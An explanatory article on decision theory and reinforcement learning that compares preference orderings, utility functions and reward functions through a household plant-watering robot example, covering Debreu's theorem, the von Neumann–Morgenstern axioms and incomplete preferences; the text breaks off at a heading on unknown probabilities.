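# Reward functions, utility functions and preference orderings: how they differ and when the difference matters

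## What are preference orderings, utility functions and reward functions?

Preference orderings, utility functions and reward functions are three formal ways to describe an agent's goals. An agent is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. A preference ordering compares options two at a time. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. A reward function gives a number to each step of the agent's activity, and the agent aims to make the sum of those numbers large. Economists and philosophers who work on decision theory, the study of rational choice, mostly use the first two. Reward functions belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns from experience how to collect reward.

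Writers often switch between preference orderings, utility functions and reward functions without saying so. Some of these conversions are exact, while others rely on assumptions that a given agent may not satisfy.

### One goal in three forms

Consider a household robot whose owner wants it to water a plant. The robot may spill and wet the carpet. It has no sensor in the soil and sees the plant only through a camera. At the end of the morning, things can stand in one of four ways:

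- A: the plant has water and the carpet is dry.
- B: the plant has water and the carpet is wet.
- C: the plant has no water and the carpet is dry.
- D: the plant has no water and the carpet is wet.

In the first form, the owner's goal is a list of comparisons. She ranks A first and D last, and she ranks B above C because she minds a dying plant more than a stain. Formally, this list is a preference relation, which specifies for each ordered pair of options whether the first is at least as good as the second. The options must be mutually exclusive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) notes that a claim to prefer a dog to a cat has several readings because it leaves open whether the person could have both. "A watered plant over a dry carpet" is ambiguous in the same way, so A to D each describe both the plant and the carpet.

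The second form, a utility function, assigns a number to each outcome. Let A have utility 10, B 6, C 0 and D −4, so that the order of the numbers matches the owner's ranking. Economists once took utility to be a quantity of pleasure, and thought a person preferred whatever gave her more of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the reversal of this view to Irving Fisher and Vilfredo Pareto around 1900. Pareto argued that because nobody could accurately measure pleasure, social scientists should make do with comparisons. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, brought magnitudes back but derived them from preferences. In the modern sense, then, A has a higher utility than B because the owner prefers A.

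The third form gives the robot a reward at each step: +10 when the soil goes from dry to wet, −4 when the carpet goes from dry to wet, and 0 on every other step. If the robot waters the soil and spills on the carpet, the morning's rewards add up to 6, which is also the utility of B. This match depends on the soil and the carpet each changing at most once. If the soil dried out by eleven and the robot watered it again, the rewards would add up to 20, although the morning would still end in A, which has a utility of 10.

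### Kinds of ordering

The symbol ≽ stands for "is at least as good as". Two other relations follow from it. An agent strictly prefers x to y when x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not; the agent is indifferent between them when both hold. Four properties separate the kinds of ordering that matter here:

- Reflexive: x ≽ x for every option x.
- Transitive: if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z.
- Complete: for every x and y, x ≽ y or y ≽ x, or both.
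- Antisymmetric: if x ≽ y and y ≽ x, then x and y are the same option.

Transitivity is the most disputed property. In a well-known counterexample, the first of 1,000 cups of coffee has no sugar, and each later cup has one grain more than the one before. A drinker who cannot taste a single grain is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups. If her preferences were transitive, she would also be indifferent between the first cup and the last, but she clearly prefers the first. Many theorists, especially economists, still treat transitivity as a requirement of rationality and attribute such cases to the limits of human perception.

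Completeness requires more rankings than everyday choice does. A person who must pick one of five objects and knows she likes the first best has no reason to rank the other four. Completeness also implies reflexivity, as Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) note in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, because a relation that ranks every pair also ranks each option against itself.

| Kind of ordering | Reflexive and transitive | Complete | Antisymmetric | Ties between different options | Unranked pairs |
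|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preorder | yes | not required | not required | allowed | allowed |
| Total preorder | yes | yes | not required | allowed | none |
| Partial order | yes | not required | yes | forbidden | allowed |
| Total order | yes | yes | yes | forbidden | none |

In the strict mathematical sense, a total order forbids ties. If the robot can fetch either a green or a red watering can, and the owner does not care which, a total order would still have to rank one can above the other. Decision theory normally assumes a total preorder instead, which ranks every pair of options but allows ties. Here, "complete preferences" means preferences that form a total preorder.

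Strictly, a "partial order" also forbids ties between different options, but many authors use the term for any transitive preferences that leave some pairs of options unranked, whether or not they include ties. The accurate name for those is a preorder that is not total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* uses "partial order" for a relation of being strictly better, which is transitive and never holds in both directions. Mathematicians would call that a strict partial order. Some philosophers also use "partial preference" for a preference about one aspect of a thing, such as a building's cost rather than its beauty. The term "incomplete preferences" avoids this confusion. It means transitive preferences that leave at least one pair of options unranked.

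An owner who is indifferent between B (the watered plant on a wet carpet) and C (the dry plant on a dry carpet) considers each at least as good as the other, while an owner who finds them incomparable considers neither at least as good as the other. Both owners may shrug when asked to choose. But if one option is slightly improved, the indifferent owner will prefer it, while the other may still have no preference.

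### Chance

The robot's actions do not always have certain results, so the owner also needs preferences over lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Suppose one method of watering always splashes and so leads to B. A second method never splashes, but it is slow, and half the time the battery runs out before the robot reaches the pot. The second method is a lottery with an even chance of A or C.

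The ranking of A over B over C does not settle which method is better because, as Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out, it leaves out how much better one outcome is than the next. Utilities include this information, so the methods can be compared by expected utility, the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. The slow method has an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, and the splashing method has 6, so the robot should splash. But the utilities 4, 3, 2 and 1 would put the four outcomes in the same order and give both methods an expected utility of 3. Choosing the right utilities requires knowing the owner's preferences between lotteries, and no utilities fit those preferences unless the preferences satisfy certain axioms.

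### Steps, states and histories

A morning's watering also involves a sequence of choices. The standard model of such a sequence is the Markov decision process. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, from Sutton and Barto's (2018) textbook on reinforcement learning, describes an agent that receives the current state of its environment at each time step and selects an action. One step later, the agent receives a reward, which is a single number, and enters a new state. The probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. TheVALUE p(s′, r | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′ with reward r after action a in state s.

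Sutton and Barto treat this independence from the past, the Markov property, as a requirement that the state include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. If the watering can holds only enough water for one pour, the state must include whether the can is full.

Their example is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. It has two states, a high and a low battery. With a high battery it can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and with a low battery it can also go back to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the robot searches on a low battery and runs flat, someone has to rescue it, and the reward is −3. One rescue therefore cancels out three cans, a trade-off that a plain list of likes and dislikes would not contain.

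In this model, Sutton and Barto count the computation of reward as part of the environment, even when it happens on a chip inside a robot, because the reward defines the task and so the agent must not be able to change it at will. The boundary between agent and environment therefore differs from the physical boundary between the robot's body and the room.

The plant-watering robot receives an observation, in this case a picture, rather than the state itself. One picture can come from several states, since soil that looks dark may be wet or in shadow. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses histories instead of states. A history is the sequence of the agent's observations and actions so far. A policy is a rule, possibly with some randomness, for what the agent does after each history. (In a Markov decision process, the policy can depend on the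 state alone.) Once the environment and the policy are fixed, each possible history of a given length has a definite probability. A policy therefore amounts to a lottery over histories, and anyone with preferences between such lotteries can compare policies.

A history leaves out whatever the agent never observes. A "world" is a full description of how things are and how they change over time, including what the agent doesn't observe. Outcomes A to D are about the world, since they concern the water in the soil regardless of what the picture looks like.

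The return is what the agent tries to make large. In the simplest case it is the plain sum of the rewards, which suits tasks with a natural end. More often later rewards count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Suppose that γ is 0.9 and that the robot fetches the can, carries it over and pours, earning the reward of 10 on the third step. The return is 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, or 4.86 if the robot also spills on that step. If the robot doesn't pour until the twentieth step, the return is about 1.35, although the outcome is still A. Discounting therefore adds a preference for speed that was not in the owner's four utilities. It also keeps the return finite when a task never ends, provided the rewards are bounded.

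Definitions of a reward function differ in how much the reward may depend on. A Markov reward depends only on the current step. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) uses a much broader definition, which allows a reward function to take the whole history as its input. Under that definition, it is easy to write a reward of 10 for the first time a plant is watered each day and nothing for any later watering. A Markov reward can do the same only if the state records whether the plant has already been watered that day.

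### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that we can understand every goal or purpose as an attempt to maximise the expected total of a "received scalar signal", a single number at each step called the reward. Bowling and colleagues trace the statement to Sutton in 2004, though on their conference slides they credit it to Sutton and Michael Littman.

Sutton and Barto support the claim with examples. Researchers have taught robots to walk with a reward proportional to forward motion at each step. For escaping a maze, the reward is often −1 per time step, which encourages the agent to get out quickly. In chess it is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. They warn that a designer should reward the goal itself, not hints about how to reach it. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to take pieces and lose the game. These examples show that reward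 is flexible, but they cannot establish a claim about all goals, and Sutton and Barto present it as a hypothesis.

If the hypothesis is true, an owner who can express a preference by ranking outcomes or giving them utilities can also express it by rewarding single steps. This holds only for preferences that meet particular conditions, which Bowling and colleagues set out to identify. They also find the word "received" ambiguous. The agent might be able to work out the reward from its own observations, or someone else, who perhaps sees more than the agent does, might supply it.

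In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare rewards to language. They argue that a reward of 7 means nothing by itself, just as a string of letters means nothing until it refers to something. On their account, the number gets its meaning from the preferences it expresses, and two different sets of numbers can express the same preferences. We can then ask which preferences rewards can express at all, just as linguists ask which meanings a grammar can express.

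This raises several questions for the robot's owner. What conditions must her preferences meet before a number for each outcome, or a sum of numbers over steps, can represent them? If she only ranked B above C, where did the 6 and the 0 come from, and what does accepting them commit her to? When the robot receives its 10, is that number based on the soil itself or on the picture of it?

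## When can an ordering be turned into numbers?

A utility function u represents a preference relation if x ≽ y holds exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y). Preferences that have such a function must be complete and transitive, because the ordering of numbers is. Of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other, and if u(x) ≥ u(y) and u(y) ≥ u(z), then u(x) ≥ u(z). Conversely, complete and transitive preferences always have a utility function when there are finitely many options, but not always when there are infinitely many.

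### Counting the options

When there are finitely many options, an ordering can be turned into numbers by counting. The University of Pittsburgh's *Preference and Utility* (2018), a set of lecture slides, gives each option a utility equal to the number of options that are no better than it, including itself. The owner of the plant-watering robot ranks A over B over C over D, so A gets 4, B gets 3, C gets 2 and D gets 1. If she were indifferent between B and C, both would get 3.

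To see why this always works, suppose x ≽ y. By transitivity, anything no better than y is also no better than x, so x's count is at least as high as y's. If x is strictly better than y, x's count also includes x itself, which y's does not include, so x gets a higher number.

Counting doesn't work when infinitely many options lie below a given one. If the options can still be put in a list (a first, a second, a third and so on), Dean's *Utility Maximization 2* gives another method, which numbers them one at a time. An option that ties with an earlier one gets the same number. Any other option gets a number above, below or between the earlier ones, according to its rank. There is always room because there is another number between any two, so no earlier number has to change.

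### A complete ordering with no utility function

Some sets of options are too large to list. Suppose an option is now a pair (w, d), where w is the amount of water in the soil and d is the amount of dry carpet, and each can be any real number. A second owner always prefers the option with more water for the plant, and considers the carpet only if the water is exactly equal. Her preferences are lexicographic, like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

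This owner can rank every pair of options, and her preferences are transitive, but no utility function represents them. Suppose there were one. For each amount of water w, she prefers (w, 1) to (w, 0), so u(w, 1) is greater than u(w, 0), and the numbers between them form an interval. If w′ is a larger amount of water, she prefers (w′, 0) to (w, 1), so the interval for w′ lies entirely above the interval for w. No two intervals therefore overlap. Each interval contains a fraction (a ratio of two whole numbers), so each amount of water could be paired with a different fraction. But the fractions can be put in a list and the real numbers cannot, so this pairing is impossible.

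Varma (1989), in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, complained that finance textbooks overlooked this, citing Fama and Miller's claim that completeness and transitivity guarantee a utility function.

One response is to give each option a vector (a list of numbers) instead of a single number. Chipman (1960) showed in *The Foundations of Utility* that vectors compared in dictionary order can represent any complete and transitive ordering. For the second owner, the pair (w, d) is such a vector. Other orderings need much longer vectors, and Varma pointed out that even an infinite list is not always enough.

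The problem also disappears if water comes only in whole millilitres. If d runs from 0 to 1, the utility w + d/2 represents the second owner's preferences, because an extra millilitre adds 1 and the carpet never adds more than ½. A robot whose sensors have limited precision can distinguish only finitely many options, so it would never have this problem when outcomes are certain. Absolute priorities cause a more practical difficulty when outcomes depend on chance.

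### Debreu's theorem

In the 1950s the economist Gérard Debreu found a condition, called continuity, that rules out cases like the second owner's. Preferences are continuous if they do not reverse in the limit. This means that if every option in a sequence is at least as good as y, and the sequence approaches x, then x is also at least as good as y. The same must hold with "no better than" in place of "at least as good as".

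The second owner's preferences fail this test. She prefers 1.1 units of water with no dry carpet to 1 unit of water with 1 unit of dry carpet, and she would still do so if the 1.1 were 1.01, 1.001 and so on. But the limit of this sequence is 1 unit of water with no dry carpet, which she likes less than 1 unit of each.

Debreu's theorem applies to options that can be described by a fixed number of real numbers, such as w and d. Preferences over such options are complete, transitive and continuous if and only if some continuous utility function represents them.

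The proof is easiest to follow when more of everything is better. We can compare any option, say (4, 1), with options that have equal amounts of both goods: (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and so on. The low ones are worse than (4, 1) and the high ones are better. Continuity guarantees that one in between is exactly as good. If it is (2, 2), then (4, 1) gets a utility of 2. The second owner has no such point, because she prefers (4, 4) to (4, 1) but prefers (4, 1) to (3.999, 3.999). The general case is harder, and according to a discussion on Economics Stack Exchange, Debreu's 1954 proof contained an error, which he corrected in 1964.

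Continuity is sufficient for a utility function to exist, but not necessary. An owner who cares only whether the soil holds more than 50 units of water has discontinuous preferences, because 50.1, 50.01 and 50.001 units all satisfy her and 50 does not. A utility function that assigns 1 to amounts above 50 units and 0 to all others still represents her preferences.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

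Choices between lotteries depend on how much better one outcome is than another. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, proposed a way to get this information from preferences alone, without asking anyone to judge the size of a preference. Suppose a man prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. He can have either a cup of coffee or a glass that has an even chance of containing tea or milk. If he takes the coffee, that is a reason to place coffee closer to tea than to milk.

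This produces consistent numbers only if his preferences between lotteries satisfy certain axioms. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's list was longer, but modern authors usually give four. Here L, M and N are lotteries, and pL + (1 − p)N means a lottery that leads to L with probability p and to N otherwise.

- **Completeness**: the owner can rank any two lotteries, and so any two ways of watering the plant, whatever their risks.
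- **Transitivity**: her rankings of lotteries are transitive. If she prefers the watering can to the hose, and the hose to leaving the plant dry, she prefers the can to leaving the plant dry.
- **Continuity**: if L ≽ M ≽ N, then for some p from 0 to 1, pL + (1 − p)N is exactly as good as M. Someone who ranks an apple over a banana over chocolate will, at some odds, be indifferent between the banana and a gamble on the apple or the chocolate.
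- **Independence**: for any N and any p above 0, L ≽ M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, one coin yields an apple on heads and chocolate on tails. Another coin, with the same weighting, yields a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. Anyone who prefers apples to bananas should prefer the first coin.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern had doubts about completeness. They thought it might be more realistic to allow for people who can neither choose between two options nor call them equally desirable, and they considered how often this happens to be a question of fact. Without completeness, a single utility function can't fully represent a person's preferences.

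The continuity axiom excludes absolute priorities, even with only four outcomes. Consider an owner who always picks the method with the higher chance of watering the plant, and considers the carpet only to break ties. She ranks A over B over C over D, so 4, 3, 2 and 1 represent her preferences between sure outcomes. Now compare B, in which the plant certainly gets water, with a gamble that leads to A with probability p and to C otherwise. If p is below 1, she prefers B, because the gamble might leave the plant dry. If p is 1, she prefers the gamble, because it always leads to A. No value of p makes her indifferent. Few owners would share her preferences, which require soaking the carpet every morning to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of a dry plant. Von Neumann and Morgenstern defended continuity on similar grounds, arguing that a small enough chance of an outcome should have very little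 influence, however desirable the outcome is.

Independence is more controversial. To defend it, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh imagine that someone has already tossed the coin but has not yet revealed the result. If it landed on the side that leads to N, the agent's choice between L and M makes no difference, and if it landed on the other side, she should choose whichever of the two she prefers. In both cases, she has no reason to change her preference between L and M because of N.

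The best-known counterexample to independence comes from the economist Maurice Allais, who in 1953 described two choices. The first is between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, with nothing otherwise. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second. This violates independence because the choices differ only in a part that both options share, which is an 89% chance of $1 million in the first and an 89% chance of nothing in the second. Independence therefore requires someone who prefers the certain million to also prefer the 11% chance of $1 million.

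People who stand by both answers have no utility function whose expected value matches their preferences. Some theorists treat the answers as a mistake. Others think it is reasonable to give extra weight to certainty, and most rival theories of choice under risk weaken or drop independence. Defenders of the axioms also use money-pump arguments, according to which a trader could exploit anyone who violates an axiom.

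### Building the utility function

If the owner satisfies all four axioms, we can construct her utilities from her choices alone. We first give the best outcome, A, a utility of 1 and the worst, D, a utility of 0.

To place B, we offer her a choice between two methods. The robot can use the splashing method, which always leads to B, or an old hose. With probability p the hose works perfectly and leads to A. Otherwise it bursts before it reaches the plant and leads to D. If the hose works 90% of the time, she chooses the hose, and if it works 50% of the time, she chooses the splashing method. By continuity, she is indifferent at some probability in between. Suppose that probability is 0.7, which gives B a utility of 0.7, and that the same procedure gives C a utility of 0.3.

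The utility of a lottery is its expected utility. The slow method, which has an even chance of A or C, gets ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.65. That is less than 0.7, so she should prefer the splashing method. The axioms explain why this calculation is right:

1. She is indifferent between C and a lottery with a 30% chance of A and a 70% chance of D. By independence, she can swap that lottery for C in the slow method without making it better or worse.
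2. The slow method is then as good as a lottery that leads to A with probability ½ + ½ × 0.3 = 0.65 and to D otherwise.
3. The splashing method is as good as a lottery that leads to A with probability 0.7 and to D otherwise.
4. Both lotteries now have the same two possible outcomes, and she prefers the one with the higher chance of A.

The same steps reduce any lottery over the four outcomes to a gamble between A and D. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is the general result that preferences between lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if some utility function represents them and assigns each lottery the expected utility of its outcomes.

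Multiplying these utilities by 14 and subtracting 4 gives 10, 5.8, 0.2 and −4, which round to the owner's original 10, 6, 0 and −4. So the 6 and the 0 approximately reflect the risks she would accept.

### Ordinal and cardinal utility

The table below applies two transformations to the owner's utilities. Both keep the four sure outcomes in the same order.

| Option | Original utility | Multiplied by 14, minus 4 | Squared |
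|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| B (splashing method) | 0.7 | 5.8 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.09 |
| D | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| Even chance of A or D | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Even chance of A or C (slow method) | 0.65 | 5.1 | 0.545 |

In the first two columns of numbers, B has a higher expected value than an even chance of A or D. In the last column it has a lower one, 0.49 against 0.5. An agent that maximised the expected value of the squared utilities would choose a hose that bursts half the time, although the owner prefers the splashing method. It would also choose the slow method over the splashing one.

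Ordinal information is only about order, so any strictly increasing transformation preserves it, including squaring these utilities. Cardinal information also includes the relative sizes of differences. In the first two columns, the gap between A and B is three quarters of the gap between B and C (0.3 against 0.4, and 4.2 against 5.6), but in the squared column the gap between A and B is larger.

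Only positive affine transformations, which multiply by a positive number and add a constant, preserve all the owner's preferences between lotteries. To see why, suppose two utility functions both represent those preferences and both give lotteries their expected utility. Rescale one of them so that the two agree on A and D. B is exactly as good as a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of D, so both functions must now give B the same number, and the same argument applies to every other option. The choice of zero and unit is therefore arbitrary, but everything else is fixed. (For rewards, adding a constant is not always harmless, since a longer task would collect it more often.)

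Ratios of utilities are therefore meaningless. B has just over twice the utility of C on the original scale and 29 times as much on the second.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared utility to temperature. When people could only tell that one thing was warmer than another, any numbers that increased with warmth would do as a scale. Gas thermometers left only the zero and the unit arbitrary, and thermodynamics later fixed the zero as well. Preferences over lotteries also leave only the zero and the unit of utility arbitrary, but the axioms provide no absolute zero.

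Pareto noticed that judgements of when two differences in utility are equal would be enough to give a cardinal scale. Von Neumann and Morgenstern objected that there was no reproducible way to observe such judgements, but lotteries provide one. Bowling and colleagues show that A is better than B by the same amount as C is better than D exactly when the agent is indifferent between an even chance of A or D and an even chance of B or C. For the robot's owner, both lotteries have an expected utility of 0.5, so the two differences are equal.

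An ordering of sure outcomes cannot provide this. *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory* (Aryal, 2025) defines a way to add and subtract improvements before giving them any numbers, so that "from B to A" plus "from D to C" is meaningful. But the framework still allows every utility function that respects the ordering. Some make the step from C to B larger than the step from B to A, and others make it smaller.

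### What does not follow from the theorem

The theorem shows that an agent's preferences match those of something that maximises expected utility, not that the agent calculates utilities. A robot could follow a fixed table of which method to use at each battery level, storing no utilities, and its choices could still satisfy the axioms. Von Neumann and Morgenstern accepted that ordinary people act in "a sphere of considerable haziness" and do not measure their utilities exactly. But they pointed out that people don't measure heat or light exactly either, and physicists had to measure them anyway.

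The numbers also don't measure felt satisfaction. B has a utility of 0.7 because of the gamble the owner would accept in exchange for it. She might accept only good odds because a watered plant pleases her almost as much with a wet carpet as with a dry one, or because she dislikes taking risks. In either case, she would make the same choices between these lotteries, and the number would be the same. Von Neumann and Morgenstern asked whether their axioms had left out the pleasure or displeasure of gambling itself. They concluded that they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate", and that a separate utility of gambling could not be stated without contradiction in their system.

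The theorem also gives no way to compare two people's utilities. Suppose the owner's housemate gives B a utility of 0.4, with A at 1 and D at 0. The splashing method then has a total utility of 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1, while a hose that works half the time has 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. But multiplying the housemate's utilities by 3 represents his preferences equally well, and the totals become 1.9 for the splashing method and 2 for the hose. Adding their utilities therefore requires a decision about how to match the two scales, which their preferences don't determine.

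Finally, the theorem doesn't describe how utility builds up over time. Von Neumann and Morgenstern avoided the issue by placing all outcomes at a single moment. The theorem still applies if each outcome is a whole history, but Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that it then treats every history as a separate item with its own number. Two mornings that differ only in their last minute could have unrelated utilities, and the four axioms provide no way to divide either utility into rewards for single steps.

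## What changes when some options cannot be compared?

A utility function ranks every pair of options, so if a robot's owner has incomplete preferences, any single utility function will include rankings that she doesn't have. A set of utility functions can represent her preferences exactly, but the robot may then have no best option.

### The small-improvement test

Suppose the owner scores watering methods on two criteria, plant health and carpet dryness. Method X scores (8, 2) and method Y scores (3, 7). She considers one method at least as good as another only if it scores at least as high on both criteria. X is better for the plant and Y for the carpet, so she finds them incomparable.

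To check whether she is indifferent between X and Y, we can improve X slightly, to (9, 2), and ask whether she now prefers it to Y. If she were indifferent, transitivity would require her to say yes, because she prefers the improved X to the original and the original would be as good as Y. But she still has no preference, because the improved X is still worse than Y for the carpet. X and Y are therefore incomparable for her rather than equally good.

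Averaging the scores hides this. With equal weights, X and Y both score 5, so they look tied. The improved X scores 5.5 and ranks above Y, although the owner does not prefer it to Y.

The improvement has to be small. If X became (8, 7), she would prefer it to Y, and we would learn nothing about the original pair.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces the test to the 1950s. Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, and in 1958 R. Duncan Luce published a version that he credited to Howard Raiffa. The best-known example comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who in 1986 described a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and a slightly improved legal career still would not seem better than the musical one. Ruth Chang later named this reasoning the small-improvement argument.

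### Sources of incomparability

Options can be incomparable when they are judged by several criteria, as with the owner's two scores. A more serious case is Jean-Paul Sartre's student in occupied France, who could either join the Free French forces in England or stay with his mother, who needed him. But using several criteria does not always make options incomparable. An owner who would always trade one point of carpet dryness for one point of plant health has complete preferences even with two criteria.

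Options can be incomparable for a group even when each member can compare them. Suppose the owner cares only about the plant and her housemate cares only about the carpet. Each can rank every method, but the household's shared preferences cover only the pairs on which both people agree, so X and Y are incomparable for the household.

**Undecided or unknown preferences.** Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, gives two further reasons to drop completeness: a person may have a limited ability to discriminate between options, and an observer may have only partial information about what she prefers. If the robot's designer has asked the owner only a few questions, asking more will fill the gaps. But if the owner has never made up her mind, there is no preference to discover yet, and asking may lead her to invent an answer.

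Raz thought that some goods cannot be ranked against each other, however much we know about them. Most people would be indignant if someone offered them money to leave their spouse for a month. Raz argued that believing companionship and money to be incomparable is part of what it takes to have such a relationship. He did not conclude that companionship is worth more than money, because then anyone who took the money would be acting against reason. Chang objected that Raz's account makes incomparability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in.

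Chang holds that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other, and that they worked in fields too different for them to be equally creative. Yet she thinks we can compare them, and calls them "on a par". To support this, she imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor. She argues that a small difference between two neighbours in the series cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart is also comparable with Michelangelo. Several philosophers have objected to this argument, which resembles the one about the thousand cups of coffee.

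Chang uses "comparable" more broadly than decision theorists do. In a preference ordering, two options on a par count as incomparable, because neither is at least as good as the other. Many philosophers call any such pair "incommensurable". Wlodek Rabinowicz explains parity without adding a new kind of preference. On his account, two options are on a par if it is rationally permissible to prefer either one.

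### Vagueness and ignorance

Other philosophers think that apparently incomparable options do have a ranking, but we don't know it. On this view, the owner might not know how much a wet carpet will bother her. She can tell that the improved X is better than the original X without knowing whether either is better than Y.

John Broome argues instead, in Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022), that "better than" is vague, just as "redder than" is. He considers all the acceptable ways to make a vague word precise, called sharpenings, and counts a statement as definitely true if it is true on every sharpening. For the owner, each sharpening could be an exact pair of weights for the two criteria. Some weights put the improved X above Y and others put it below, so neither is definitely better. But with any exact weights, one method scores higher or they tie. It is therefore definitely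 true that the improved X is better, Y is better or they are equally good, although none of these three possibilities is definitely true. If the methods were incomparable, all three would be false.

Broome once supported this view with his "collapsing principle". Suppose the student's journey to England could range from very dangerous to easy, and that for some versions in the middle, leaving and staying are definitely incomparable. This middle zone presumably has vague edges. Just beyond one edge, staying is definitely not better than leaving, but it is unclear whether leaving is better than staying. Broome found this puzzling, because leaving seems to have the advantage. The collapsing principle implies that leaving is then definitely better. That contradicts the assumption that it is unclear, so the zone cannot have a vague edge. Broome inferred that there is no such zone.

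Luke Elson found a counterexample to the collapsing principle. Suppose he prefers any large country to any country that isn't large as a holiday destination, and cares about nothing else. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not better than France, and it is unclear whether France is better than Ireland. The principle then implies that France is definitely better, so France must be definitely large. The same reasoning about France and China implies that France is definitely not large. Broome accepts the counterexample but considers it contrived, and still thinks the principle may hold in common cases.

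Broome's other argument is that incomparability seems to come in degrees. A safer journey strengthens the case for leaving even when it doesn't settle the matter. Vagueness can explain this, because more sharpenings favour leaving when the journey is safer. In the owner's case, X beats Y only if the plant's weight is above 1/2, while the improved X beats Y at any weight above 5/11. If both versions of X were definitely incomparable with Y, the improvement would not bring X any closer to beating Y. Broome calls this evidence inconclusive too, since further assumptions could explain the degrees in another way. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* (2009) also disputes that vagueness rules out incomparability, and presents a formal model that contains both.

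### Sets of utility functions

Whichever explanation is right, a robot's designer has several utility functions that agree on some pairs of options and disagree on others. A multi-utility representation is a set of such functions for which x ≽ y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in the set. The plant score and the carpet score form such a set for the owner's preferences.

Any reflexive and transitive preferences have a representation of this kind. For each option z, define a function that gives 1 to every option at least as good as z and 0 to the rest. If x ≽ y, then whenever y ≽ z, transitivity implies x ≽ z, so x gets a 1 from every function that gives y a 1. Conversely, suppose x scores at least as high as y on every function. By reflexivity, the function for y gives y a 1, so it also gives x a 1, which means that x ≽ y.

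This construction works even for the owner who always puts water ahead of carpet, whose complete preferences no single utility function can represent. But each function in the set jumps from 0 to 1, so a tiny change in an option can cause that jump in its utility. Aryal credits Evren and Ok (2011) with characterising when a set of continuous functions can represent preferences instead.

For lotteries, the functions' expected values must also match the preferences. Robert Aumann studied this problem in 1962. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe—Aumann Representation* (Duarte, 2026) quotes a passage in which he called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory and found it hard to accept even as a standard of rationality. He kept versions of the other axioms and obtained a single utility function. If the owner prefers one lottery to another, the preferred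 lottery has a higher expected utility, and if she is indifferent, the two are equal. But a higher expected utility does not show that she prefers that lottery, because she may be unable to compare the two.

The equal-weight average is a utility function of Aumann's kind. Any method that is at least as good on both criteria and better on one has a higher average, so a robot that maximises the average never chooses a method the owner considers worse than another available one. But nobody could recover her preferences from the averages alone, since 5.5 is greater than 5 whether or not she prefers the improved X to Y. *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 1995) states that Aumann's argument does not extend to infinitely many outcomes.

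Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, assumed the standard axioms for lotteries except completeness, and outcomes that form a compact metric space. (Any finite set of outcomes qualifies, and so do the amounts of water from 0 to 1 litre.) They proved that there is then a set of utility functions such that one lottery is at least as good as another if and only if every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. Different sets can represent the same preferences. If a set consists of the plant score and the carpet score, adding their equal-weight average changes nothing, because a lottery that does at least as well on both scores also does at least as well on their average. The set is unique apart from differences of this kind.

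Someone can have incomplete preferences without being as cautious as the owner. Suppose a third owner is sure only that the plant deserves between 40% and 80% of the weight. Scores change linearly with the weight, so she only needs to check the two extremes. She still finds X and Y incomparable, because X loses by 4.4 to 5.4 at 40% and wins by 6.8 to 3.8 at 80%. But she prefers X to a method that scores (6, 3), although that method is better for the carpet, because X wins by 4.4 to 4.2 at 40% and by 6.8 to 5.4 at 80%. As she narrows the range, she can rank more pairs, and a single weight gives her complete preferences.

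The usual continuity axiom for complete preferences requires some gamble between A and D (the best and worst outcomes) to be exactly as good as B (a watered plant on a wet carpet). But an owner may know only that B is worse than A and better than D. Its utility could then be any number between 0 and 1, and she could not rank B against a hose that works 99% of the time, or one that works 1% of the time. Seidenfeld and colleagues give an example of this form. Both they and Nau therefore use a continuity axiom about limits, as Debreu does.

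### Unknown probabilities

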